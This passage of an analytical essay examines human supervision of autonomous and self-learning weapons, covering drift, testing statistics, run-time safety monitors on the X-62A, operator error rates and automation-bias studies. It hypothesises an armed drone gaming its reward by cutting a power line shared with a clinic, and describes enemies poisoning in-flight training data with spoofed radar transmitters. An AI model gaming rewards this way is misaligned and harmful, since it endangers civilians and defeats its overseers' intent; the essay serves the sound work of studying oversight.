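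A similar failure of communication contributed to a worse accident in January 2020. An Iranian air defence crew, on high alert for American cruise missiles, shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. Iranian officials said that the operator had tried and failed to reach his superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to decide. The evidence suggests that the system was in manual mode, so it can be dangerous for a crew to be cut off from its commanders whether or not the software is allowed to fire on its own.

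### How much supervision fixed rules need

These cases do not justify leaving a weapon unsupervised just because its rules are fixed, but they differ greatly in how much supervision they support.

People can probably supervise a weapon like C-RAM adequately without approving each shot. Its targets are unlike almost anything civilian, it covers a small area for short periods, and people keep its map of the airspace up to date. The person in charge needs the authority to switch the weapon on and off, and a reason to believe these conditions still hold.

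Crews should normally approve each engagement when a weapon like Patriot operates in a crowded sky, but requiring approval for every target can make the weapon too slow. After the shootings, new rules required Patriot crews to get authorisation from the Air Force before each firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, thought this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait. A better compromise would require approval whenever friendly or civilian aircraft could resemble the target, and reserve automatic fire for periods of heavy missile attack.

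Even requiring the crew's approval may fail to prevent a mistake. In the F/A-18 case, the battery's crew saw a ballistic missile on the screen. An operator who sees only the system's own icons has little basis for disagreeing with them. Approval is therefore a much better safeguard if the crew can check a track against another radar, a list of flight plans or a headquarters with a wider view. If those links are down, the battery should hold fire against anything that might be an aircraft, unless the danger from an incoming missile clearly outweighs the risk of a mistake.

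When nobody can intervene after launch, as with a mine or version A without a data link, human control depends entirely on limits set beforehand. A commander could reasonably send version A for twenty minutes over an area that scouts have just checked, but not for nine hours over a region with hospitals and moving radars.

In each of these cases, the supervisor mainly has to watch the surroundings, including air traffic, people near the target and whether the original threat still exists. With a weapon that learns in operation, someone also has to check whether its response to those surroundings has changed.

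## Whether learning can be kept within predictable bounds

How hard it is to check a weapon that has changed depends on what an update does to its parameters. A toy classifier with a single parameter is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it measures only the height *m*, in metres, of whatever stands on a vehicle's roof, and computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*w* × *m*))

where *w* is the parameter. Training starts at *w* = 0.5. Engineers show the classifier a radar vehicle with a 2-metre mast, and it scores 0.731. The right answer is 1, so the training procedure makes a correction:

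new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (right answer − score) × *m*

The engineers chose the step size, 0.1. The parameter rises to 0.554, and the same vehicle now scores 0.752. Real image classifiers have millions of parameters and work from pixels, but their training, called gradient descent, repeatedly makes much the same correction to every parameter at once.

The correction also raised the score of a lorry with a 1-metre roof rack from 0.622 to 0.635, though nobody had shown the classifier a lorry. Every score depends on the same parameter, so engineers can't correct one without affecting the others. They have to test the classifier again to find out what else changed.

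### What freezing does and does not fix

Freezing the model stops the software from making the correction. If training ends at *w* = 1.5, a radar with a 2-metre mast scores 0.953, just above the attack threshold of 0.95, and the lorry scores 0.818. Each will keep the same score on every flight.

Now a mobile crane with a 7-metre jib drives past. The crane scores more than 0.9999, higher than any radar the engineers used, although no training picture contained a crane. Training had adjusted the formula to give sensible answers for masts of one or two metres, and the formula extends the same trend to longer ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that the training data included anything similar. In this toy case, engineers could bar attacks on anything with a mast above 3 metres. With pictures, it is much harder to define the range that training covered.

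A trained model can become less useful when its input changes and the model does not, as Ukraine's defence ministry found in 2022. A team called Avengers had trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. When Russian forces left the north of the country, traffic on those roads largely stopped and the team had to analyse drone footage instead, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. The roadside models became much less useful.

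### What learning in operation adds

A system that keeps learning could in principle have adjusted to the new footage by itself. But the same adjustments can also lead, in several ways, to behavior nobody intended.

Drift is the gradual accumulation of small changes, and its size depends heavily on whether those changes go in the same direction. If each update moves a lorry's score up or down by 0.02 at random, the score will typically have moved by about 0.2 after 100 updates, because most of the steps cancel out. If every step goes the same way, 50 updates are enough to take the score from 0 to 1.

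Version C, the radar hunter that retrains its image classifier in flight, learns only when its seeker picks up a listed radar signal, so every new example carries the label "radar". In the toy classifier, the term (right answer − score) is then always positive and *w* can only rise. After roughly a thousand updates on the same 2-metre radar, *w* reaches 3 and the lorry with the roof rack scores 0.953, so the munition would now attack it. The classifier has lost a distinction it learned in its original training, which engineers call forgetting. The usual remedy is to store some of the old pictures, including civilian ones, and mix them into each update, which protects the distinctions those pictures happen to cover.

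A third problem arises in reinforcement learning, where software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually repeats the actions that brought the highest rewards. The reward rarely captures everything people want. Shield AI (2025), a company that trained software to fly a fighter aircraft in mock combat, reports that pilots found the software too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. This worked because people were watching and the training took place between flights. Suppose a reusable armed drone learned during operations and received a reward whenever a radar signal stopped. It would receive the same reward for cutting a power line that the radar shared with a clinic as for destroying the radar, and there might be no pilot present to object.

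The enemy can also supply the data, and against version C this would take no hacking. If the enemy placed a few cheap transmitters that copy a listed radar signal beside parked buses, the munition would collect pictures of buses labelled as radars. Transmitters placed beside bare rocks might spoil its recognition of real radars. Frozen models can be misled too. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies collect some of their training data from social media, where an enemy could plant misleading pictures. But people have time to check that data and test the trained model before anyone flies it.

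### How much testing is enough

Testing an image classifier for mistaken attacks means showing it pictures of civilian objects and counting how many score above the threshold. Suppose the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became very unlikely, say a 5 per cent chance:

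(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With a single failure in those 3,000, they could claim only a rate below about 1 in 630.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per vehicle may be too high. At that rate, a munition that passes 100 civilian vehicles in a flight has almost a 10 per cent chance of attacking at least one of them. To bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000 per flight, the rate per vehicle has to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Software can score that many pictures in an afternoon, but someone has to collect them, and they have to resemble what the munition will meet. Three thousand photographs of the same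 twenty lorries amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

All of this also applies to fixed-rule weapons, but the evidence can expire sooner for a system that keeps learning. Version A and the frozen version B are the same on their hundredth flight as in the test, so the test result holds as long as their surroundings stay the same. Version C's classifier changes with each update, so 3,000 clean trials describe it only as it was at launch.

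They are not quite worthless, provided that engineers can bound the change. The new version can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two decide differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases in which the versions disagree

Engineers can estimate how often an update changes the classifier's decisions by running the old and new versions on the same pictures, without knowing the right answers. If they guarantee that no update changes the decision in more than 1 case in 1,000, a classifier that started with an error bound of 1 in 1,000 has a bound of 2 in 1,000 after one update and 11 in 1,000, or about 1 in 90, after ten. The original test evidence therefore weakens gradually with each update. Without such a guarantee, testers have to begin again after an update, and there is no time for that when a munition is already over enemy territory.

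Most of this problem disappears if every attack also requires a positive result from the launch copy of the classifier, because the limit on mistakes found in the original test still applies for any given picture.

### A simple controller that takes over

Testing asks how the learned software will behave. Run-time limits start from the assumption that nobody can be sure, and put something simpler in charge of the boundaries. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the basic arrangement, which works as follows:

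1. A complex controller, such as a trained network or a human pilot, proposes a command. Nobody has to verify this part.
2. A monitor checks the state of the vehicle against boundaries that people set beforehand.
3. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, continuously works out a safe command of its own.
4. A piece of decision logic passes on the complex controller's command while the vehicle is safe and switches to the backup when a violation is imminent.

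A monitor's hardest task is to detect an imminent violation in time to prevent it. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must begin its turn at least one turn radius away. In a level turn, that radius is *V*² ÷ (*g* × tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. A jet at 200 metres per second, banked at 60 degrees, needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn, and a small munition at 50 metres per second, banked at 45 degrees, needs about 255 metres.

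Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this by having the software repeatedly simulate its own backup manoeuvre. Let *h* be a number that is positive while the aircraft is inside its limits, such as its height above a minimum altitude, and let *x*ₜ be the state it would reach *t* seconds after the backup took over. The software computes the margin

*M* = the smaller of: the lowest value of *h*(*x*ₜ) between now and time *T*, and *h*_b(*x*_T)

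where *h*_b is positive once the aircraft has completed the manoeuvre and reached a condition that it can hold safely. As long as *M* is not negative, the aircraft still has a way out. As *M* shrinks, the software gradually mixes the backup's commands into the pilot's, so the pilot feels a growing resistance instead of a sudden takeover.

Singletary and colleagues tried this in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-load, the force that presses the pilot into the seat. In one test, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. They report success on all 14 test points.

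The aircraft overshot its g-limits by fractions of a g, whereas the method's model of the aircraft assumes that g-load follows commands without overshoot. A mathematical guarantee of this kind covers only the model, so engineers have to set the limit some way inside the real one. The flights also did not test the limits on a learned controller, although the method treats commands from a person and a program the same way.

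Limits like these suit weapons in one respect, because the safest backup is often simply not to attack. A munition can do this when it reaches the edge of its area or the end of its permitted time, but a ship's gun facing an incoming missile cannot safely hold fire. The limits also still apply however much the software has learned, as long as the learning cannot alter them. An armed force can therefore guarantee, within the accuracy of its sensors and models, that version C stays below a certain speed, above a certain altitude and inside a certain area.

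This method can't guarantee that version C attacks only military objectives. For altitude, engineers can write *h* as the height minus the minimum, and an altimeter supplies the height. To enforce distinction, they would need an *h* that is positive when the person ahead is a combatant and negative when the person is a civilian, and no instrument measures that. They could train a second classifier to estimate it, but then the monitor would be another learned component that needs testing. A rule such as "no attack within 300 metres of any building on this list" is enforceable, and it protects the people in those buildings if the list is complete, but it doesn't protect civilians elsewhere, such as a family on the road.

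Position limits also depend on accurate navigation, which interference can disrupt in war. CSIS describes widespread jamming of satellite navigation in Ukraine. If interference shifts a munition's estimate of its position by three kilometres, the area the monitor enforces shifts by the same distance, and the monitor will report no violation.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A has also flown under the control of learned software. It is a two-seat jet that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, the original flight computer keeps running alongside the experimental system. A safety pilot on board can disengage the experimental system at any time, and the aircraft can do so automatically if it detects unsafe commands.

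AI agents, programs trained to fly the aircraft, first took control in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, some with agents for long-range combat and others with agents for dogfighting, all against simulated opponents. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the dogfighting programme, reported no major issues but some differences between the flights and the simulations (*ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

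In 2023 the agents flew against F-16s with human pilots, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. It also reports that the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall*, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, who later flew in the agents' aircraft, said the agents had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot.

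The 21 flights are impressive as flying, but they can establish little about reliability. Even if all of them had been free of interventions, the testing arithmetic would give an upper bound of about 13 per cent per flight on the rate of interventions. That bound would not apply to any particular agent, because engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. The flights are much better evidence that people can try out unproven agents safely if they have an independent way to switch them off.

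#### Did the agents learn in flight?

Official descriptions are sometimes imprecise about when the agents learn. Hatch and Kozaitis write in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* of developing and testing flying capabilities "in real-time using machine learning", which could suggest that the agents retrained themselves in the air.

More detailed accounts, however, place the X-62A agents' learning on the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers trained the agents in simulation, flew them, updated them with the flight data and flew the new versions, sometimes within hours. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024) likewise reports that the flight data went back into the simulator for further training. None of these accounts states outright that the parameters stayed fixed during a flight,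 but the agents are best classed as frozen learned systems that engineers retrained very often. Their record therefore offers little evidence about learning in operation.

#### Later results

In 2025 a project called Have Remy tested agents that dodge simulated missiles. The magazine Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of them and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range of variation. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen live flights. The crew selected an agent on a tablet, let it fly, and took over when the scenario ended or the agent exceeded its safety parameters.

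According to a test engineer on board, one agent tried to go left by banking right and pushing the nose down, and the crew floated out of their seats. Nobody had expected this from a frozen agent that had passed several levels of simulation. A g-limiter with the settings used in the 2024 tests, which allowed nothing below 0.2 g, would have prevented the manoeuvre without anyone having to foresee it.

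*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A trials had not yet included: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The Air Force has since added real sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. A parallel programme tested improved safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits set by its users.

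Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which appears to describe the same infrared trials, reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. These are the manufacturer's own figures. Even if all 27 were successes, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 10 per cent. The agents had to fly into position behind a known target, but they did not have to decide whether it was a lawful one.

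### What is in service

None of the public sources from 2025 or 2026 considered here identifies a fielded weapon that learns while in use. The ICRC says air-defence systems, which can be autonomous weapons, generally run simple, rule-based software. It also sees a trend towards more complex AI.

Drawing on dozens of interviews, CSIS found that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not good enough. AI performs particular functions there, such as recognising vehicles or steering a drone on its final approach. Russian developers say that Tyuvik drones can strike autonomously once operators have determined the targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that the drones' autopilot relies on image recognition and map data loaded before the flight. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI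 and computer vision systems in use against enemy targets, and describes the neural networks as trained on collected battlefield data.

This does not prove that no such weapon exists, because armed forces keep details of their software secret and an observer who sees one drone strike cannot tell whether the drone's parameters changed in flight. Software that keeps a camera fixed on a target is a borderline case. It may update its stored image of the target from frame to frame, as many civilian tracking programs do, but manufacturers seldom explain whether theirs does. If such a tracker shifts from a tank to a passing car, that is a small but real instance of drift. Since a person has usually picked the target already, the tracker falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

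The debate about weapons that learn in operation is mainly about weapons that armed forces might build. For the systems they already have, whose models do not learn during use, the more pressing issue is how often people replace one model with another.

### Retraining between missions

CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because these run on cheap chips and partly because engineers can retrain them quickly. Engineers need to do so because Russian forces keep changing their camouflage and decoys, and recognition models lose accuracy without new data.

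The best-documented example is Zvook, a sensor network that uses microphones covering about 20,000 square kilometres to detect drones and cruise missiles. A trained model sorts the sounds. When a new type of drone appears, the team takes about a week to collect enough recordings, then retrains the model and upgrades every station remotely. Zvook does not fire at anything, but the same update cycle would suit the frozen version B.

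Under this arrangement, people check what the system has learned before releasing each update, which is a much better time to do it than mid-flight. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same pictures, examine the cases where the results differ, and keep the old version if they aren't satisfied. Lawyers can decide whether the change needs a fresh review. But any error they miss goes out to every unit at once.

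Ukraine has some of what a serious release check requires. The Avengers team built a validation dataset of test pictures kept apart from the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes pictures of the tank in different colours, with camouflage, in bushes and under anti-drone netting. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, so they do not handle the sensitive footage themselves.

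The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that its platform for training models, Avengers Labs, has 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield and detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in its video streams. The detection rate measures missed targets, which are mostly a military problem. The rate of false alarms matters more for civilians, and testers need thousands of pictures of buses, tractors and ambulances to measure it. The ministry says the dataset includes tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, but doesn't give a figure for civilian objects.

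Frequent releases also make the test less reliable. If engineers train twenty candidate models every week and release the one that does best on the same 3,000 pictures, they will come to favour models that happen to suit those pictures. After a few months, a test with no failures will no longer support the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. They can avoid this by testing the chosen model on a second set of pictures that nobody uses to choose between models, and replacing that set regularly. At one release a week, the supply of fresh, correctly labelled pictures will probably limit them more than computing power.

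The operator can still catch an error that the release check missed, since the ministry says that a person makes the final decision on each target. But a drone that has locked on can continue to its target after jamming has cut the link, so the operator has to spot the error before the link is cut.

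## Whether an operator can act as a fail-safe

Spotting an error is only the first thing a fail-safe has to do. Suppose that version B, the radar hunter with a frozen image classifier, is flying under supervision and starts its dive towards a school bus. To save the bus, the operator must:

1. notice that something is wrong, which means looking at the right picture at the right moment;
2. understand it well enough to act, since a blurred box on wheels could be a bus or a radar van;
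3. have the authority to abort and enough time to use it;
4. have a working link, so that the command reaches the munition before it strikes.

If any step fails, the munition hits the bus. When an attack needs the operator's approval, a mistaken one goes ahead only if the operator authorises it, either having missed the error or being too hurried to look.

### How the chances combine

Some invented figures show how quickly the chances shrink. Suppose the system errs in 2 per cent of its attacks. For any such error, the operator has a 0.7 chance of noticing it and a 0.5 chance of being in time, and there is a 0.8 chance that the link works. The share of errors the operator prevents is

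0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28

and the share of attacks that still go wrong is

0.02 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.0144

In 10,000 attacks, the system would make 200 mistakes and the operator would stop 56 of them, or 28 per cent, so 1.44 per cent of attacks would still go wrong. This assumes that operators always understand what they notice and always have the authority to act. If each condition held only nine times in ten, operators would prevent about 23 per cent of the mistakes.

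Multiplying the chances also assumes that they are independent, so that a broken link, for example, is no more common when time is short. That is unlikely in war, where a jammer can both delay the picture and block the abort command. If the failures cluster on the same attacks, the operator does better than the formula suggests and could prevent up to 50 per cent of errors. If they fall on different attacks, the operator could prevent none, because the 30 per cent that go unnoticed, the 50 per cent that leave no time and the 20 per cent without a link add up to 100 per cent. The three figures are therefore of little use without tests of how the failures occur together.

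In this calculation, giving operators more time to act would prevent more errors than helping them notice every error. Raising the chance of acting in time from 0.5 to 0.9 would let operators prevent about 50 per cent of errors. An operator who noticed every error would prevent only 40 per cent, because half of the errors leave too little time to act.

Requiring the same operator to approve each attack would reduce mistaken attacks even further. If they refused every mistaken attack they noticed and never approved an attack without seeing it, at most 0.6 per cent of proposed attacks would go wrong. But at least a fifth of proposed attacks would never happen, because the link would be down. An armed force can often accept that when hunting radars, but not when a missile is approaching one of its ships.

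### Seconds to decide, and several weapons at once

A missile flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, would hit a ship about 29 seconds after the ship's radar detected it 20 kilometres away. The operator would have only part of that time.

Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point 22 seconds after detection. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so it must leave by the 17th second. If the radar takes 5 seconds to establish a track and the launch takes 2, the operator has about 10 seconds to decide whether the track is a missile or an airliner. That is enough time to check a second display, but probably not to call headquarters. Detecting the missile at 40 kilometres would add 29 seconds, and the operator could use nearly all of them, so a better radar might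 improve human control more than extra training.

The operator of a radar hunter usually has longer, because the munition can circle before it attacks. Time becomes short when one person supervises many munitions. Suppose each dive lasts 30 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to check a picture. That is ample time for one munition. If twelve dive at once, the operator can check only three, so the chance of being in time falls to 0.25 and the share of errors prevented falls to 14 per cent. Staggering the attacks would solve this, but an armed force has good reason to attack all at once, because doing so overwhelms the defences. This makes Murphy and Burke's formula, which assigns twenty-five people to twelve munitions, look less excessive.

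### What the experiments measured

Whether an operator notices a machine's error depends partly on how they treat its advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept advice without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust. Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

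Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a suggestion attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and a label described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing and training.

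People with the least background in AI switched their answers in about 20 per cent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of their five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to keep their original answers, and a trained crew should have more reason to do so.

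The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

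When the robot disagreed with them, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and 423 people in an online version did so in 67.3 per cent. After these disagreements, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

These participants could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which made deferring to it understandable. The experiments show how ordinary people behave when they are unsure and have no way to check. The results apply less to a trained crew with a clear view of the situation, but a crew that sees only a system's own icons, as in the Patriot shootings, may be in a similar position to Holbrook's students.

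### Do military personnel do better?

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

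Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the public did, and took the test three years later. They were also students working at computers, so the results may not apply to tired crews under fire.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about as often as the public did. This figure looks too high, because only about half the trials contained correct advice and the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of it. The count apparently includes cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer, which doesn't indicate distrust.

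*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 81 officer cadets in Australia controlled a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the cadets shot correctly, though with 81 participants the study could have missed a small effect. A longer report by the same team, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

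*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which has the largest military sample, describes two experiments with a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what is apparently the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but that this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

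This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But it compares trust in two sources, and a fail-safe has to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Officers could approve fewer of a machine's suggestions overall and still approve the bad ones. They may also take more care in a study than on the three-hundredth target of a campaign. Self-reports have a similar weakness. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, nobody in the group with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people may not notice that they are deferring.

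Together, the results suggest that people resist wrong advice fairly well when they can see the answer for themselves, but badly when they can't. However, the recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission, in tasks that prompt people for a decision every few seconds. This leaves a large gap, because a supervisor has to interrupt an attack that will otherwise go ahead, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not measure errors of omission.

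They also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The operator therefore becomes less useful as the weapon improves, but the better weapon is not more dangerous overall. If a system's error rate fell from 2 to 0.5 per cent and the operator's chance of noticing an error fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the share of attacks that go wrong would still fall from 1.44 to 0.44 per cent.

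### The *Vincennes* and Petrov

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. The US Navy's investigation reported that crew members told the captain the aircraft was descending and had sent a military code, when Aegis had recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian one. On that account, the crew misread correct data and did not knowingly overrule the system.

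The *Vincennes* shot down the airliner despite having accurate data. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew feared an air attack. They had minutes to decide, but spent part of that time confirming what they already believed.

The opposite happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more, but Stanislav Petrov, an officer at an early-warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

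Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to respond to it, and he was not supervising an autonomous weapon. But he had much of what a fail-safe needs, including a second source of information, a few minutes to think and a working telephone. He also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the alarm did not match it. On the *Vincennes*, the crew's expectations made a false threat more believable. It would be unwise to design a system that relies on its operator acting as Petrov did, since another officer on the same shift might have passed on the warning.

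### Brief approvals in Gaza and Iran

Reports about AI in recent wars mostly concern decision aids, which are not autonomous weapons. Two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel, search intelligence data and suggest people or places to attack. A person decides whether to strike, and other forces carry out the attack. Mimran, a specialist in military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations over targets. He describes the Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such systems. The reports still matter here because a person who approves a machine's suggestion has to notice errors, much as a weapon's operator does.

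Israel has used software to help produce targets in Gaza, but how carefully people checked the results is disputed. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the 20-second claim was probably wrong. They also think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had chosen to accept.

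Outsiders cannot settle this without records of individual approvals. Even a confirmed figure of 20 seconds would be ambiguous, because it could cover the whole review or only the signature at the end of a long investigation. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts could finish the ten-minute checks in roughly eight working weeks, so if the short approvals did happen, they reflected a choice about staffing and pace more than a limit on what people can do. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the accepted level of confidence, a more alert officer at the last step would have changed little, because the commanders had already accepted the errors.

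In the war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. The faster delivery of information is not evidence that officers approved targets without properly checking them, because it does not indicate how long anyone spent on those checks.

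Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with software that could suggest 50 a day. Ten analysts each working eight hours every day would have 292 hours of labour for each target under the human process, and about an hour and a half with the software. He worries less about automation bias than about lawful destruction on a scale that armed forces could not previously achieve. But errors are also a concern, because more suggestions leave less time to check each one unless the number of analysts grows too.

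### Supervising a system that changes

Operators get better at noticing errors as they learn what a system tends to get wrong. Someone who has watched version B for a month may know that it confuses radar vans with cement mixers at dusk, and will check its classifications more carefully then. This knowledge stays useful as long as the classifier and its surroundings stay much the same.

Version C retrains its classifier in flight, so the operator's knowledge of its mistakes can go out of date without any sign on the screen. An operator who has never seen it attack an ordinary lorry has no reason to watch lorries closely and may miss the first such attack. Learning can therefore weaken the safeguard just as errors become more common. Suppose that drift doubles the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent and that the operator, still looking for the old mistakes, has only a 0.4 chance of noticing the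 new ones. The share of errors the operator prevents then falls from 28 to 16 per cent, and the share of attacks that go wrong rises from 1.44 to 3.36 per cent.

None of the experiments above tested people with a system that learned as they used it. The nearest evidence is how people responded to advice labelled as coming from a source "still undergoing testing and being trained". West Point cadets switched their answers in 4.6 per cent of trials after such advice, compared with 8.5 per cent after advice from a well-tested source. Young members of the public made almost no distinction. Trained operators might therefore be suitably wary of a learning weapon, provided that somebody reminds them it is still learning. The cadets saw the label each time, but Version C would be labelled well-tested at launch, when that was accurate, and might still carry the same label two hours later, when it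 no longer was.

Frozen systems can cause a milder form of the problem. If engineers retrain version B every week, its operators have to forget some of the weaknesses they knew about and discover new ones. But the armed force knows when each change happens, so it can brief them before the next flight. It can do the same after correcting a rule in version A.

The copy of the launch classifier that could veto version C's attacks could also help the operator supervising it. If the screen showed both classifiers' scores for every target, the operator would immediately notice the lorry whose score had climbed from 0.40 to 0.96, even without understanding how the classifier had changed. Comparing the scores would not reveal errors that both classifiers shared.

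### Who takes the blame

In the first calculation, 144 of every 10,000 attacks go wrong even though an operator is watching a screen and has an abort button. Each time, investigators will be tempted to conclude that the operator failed.

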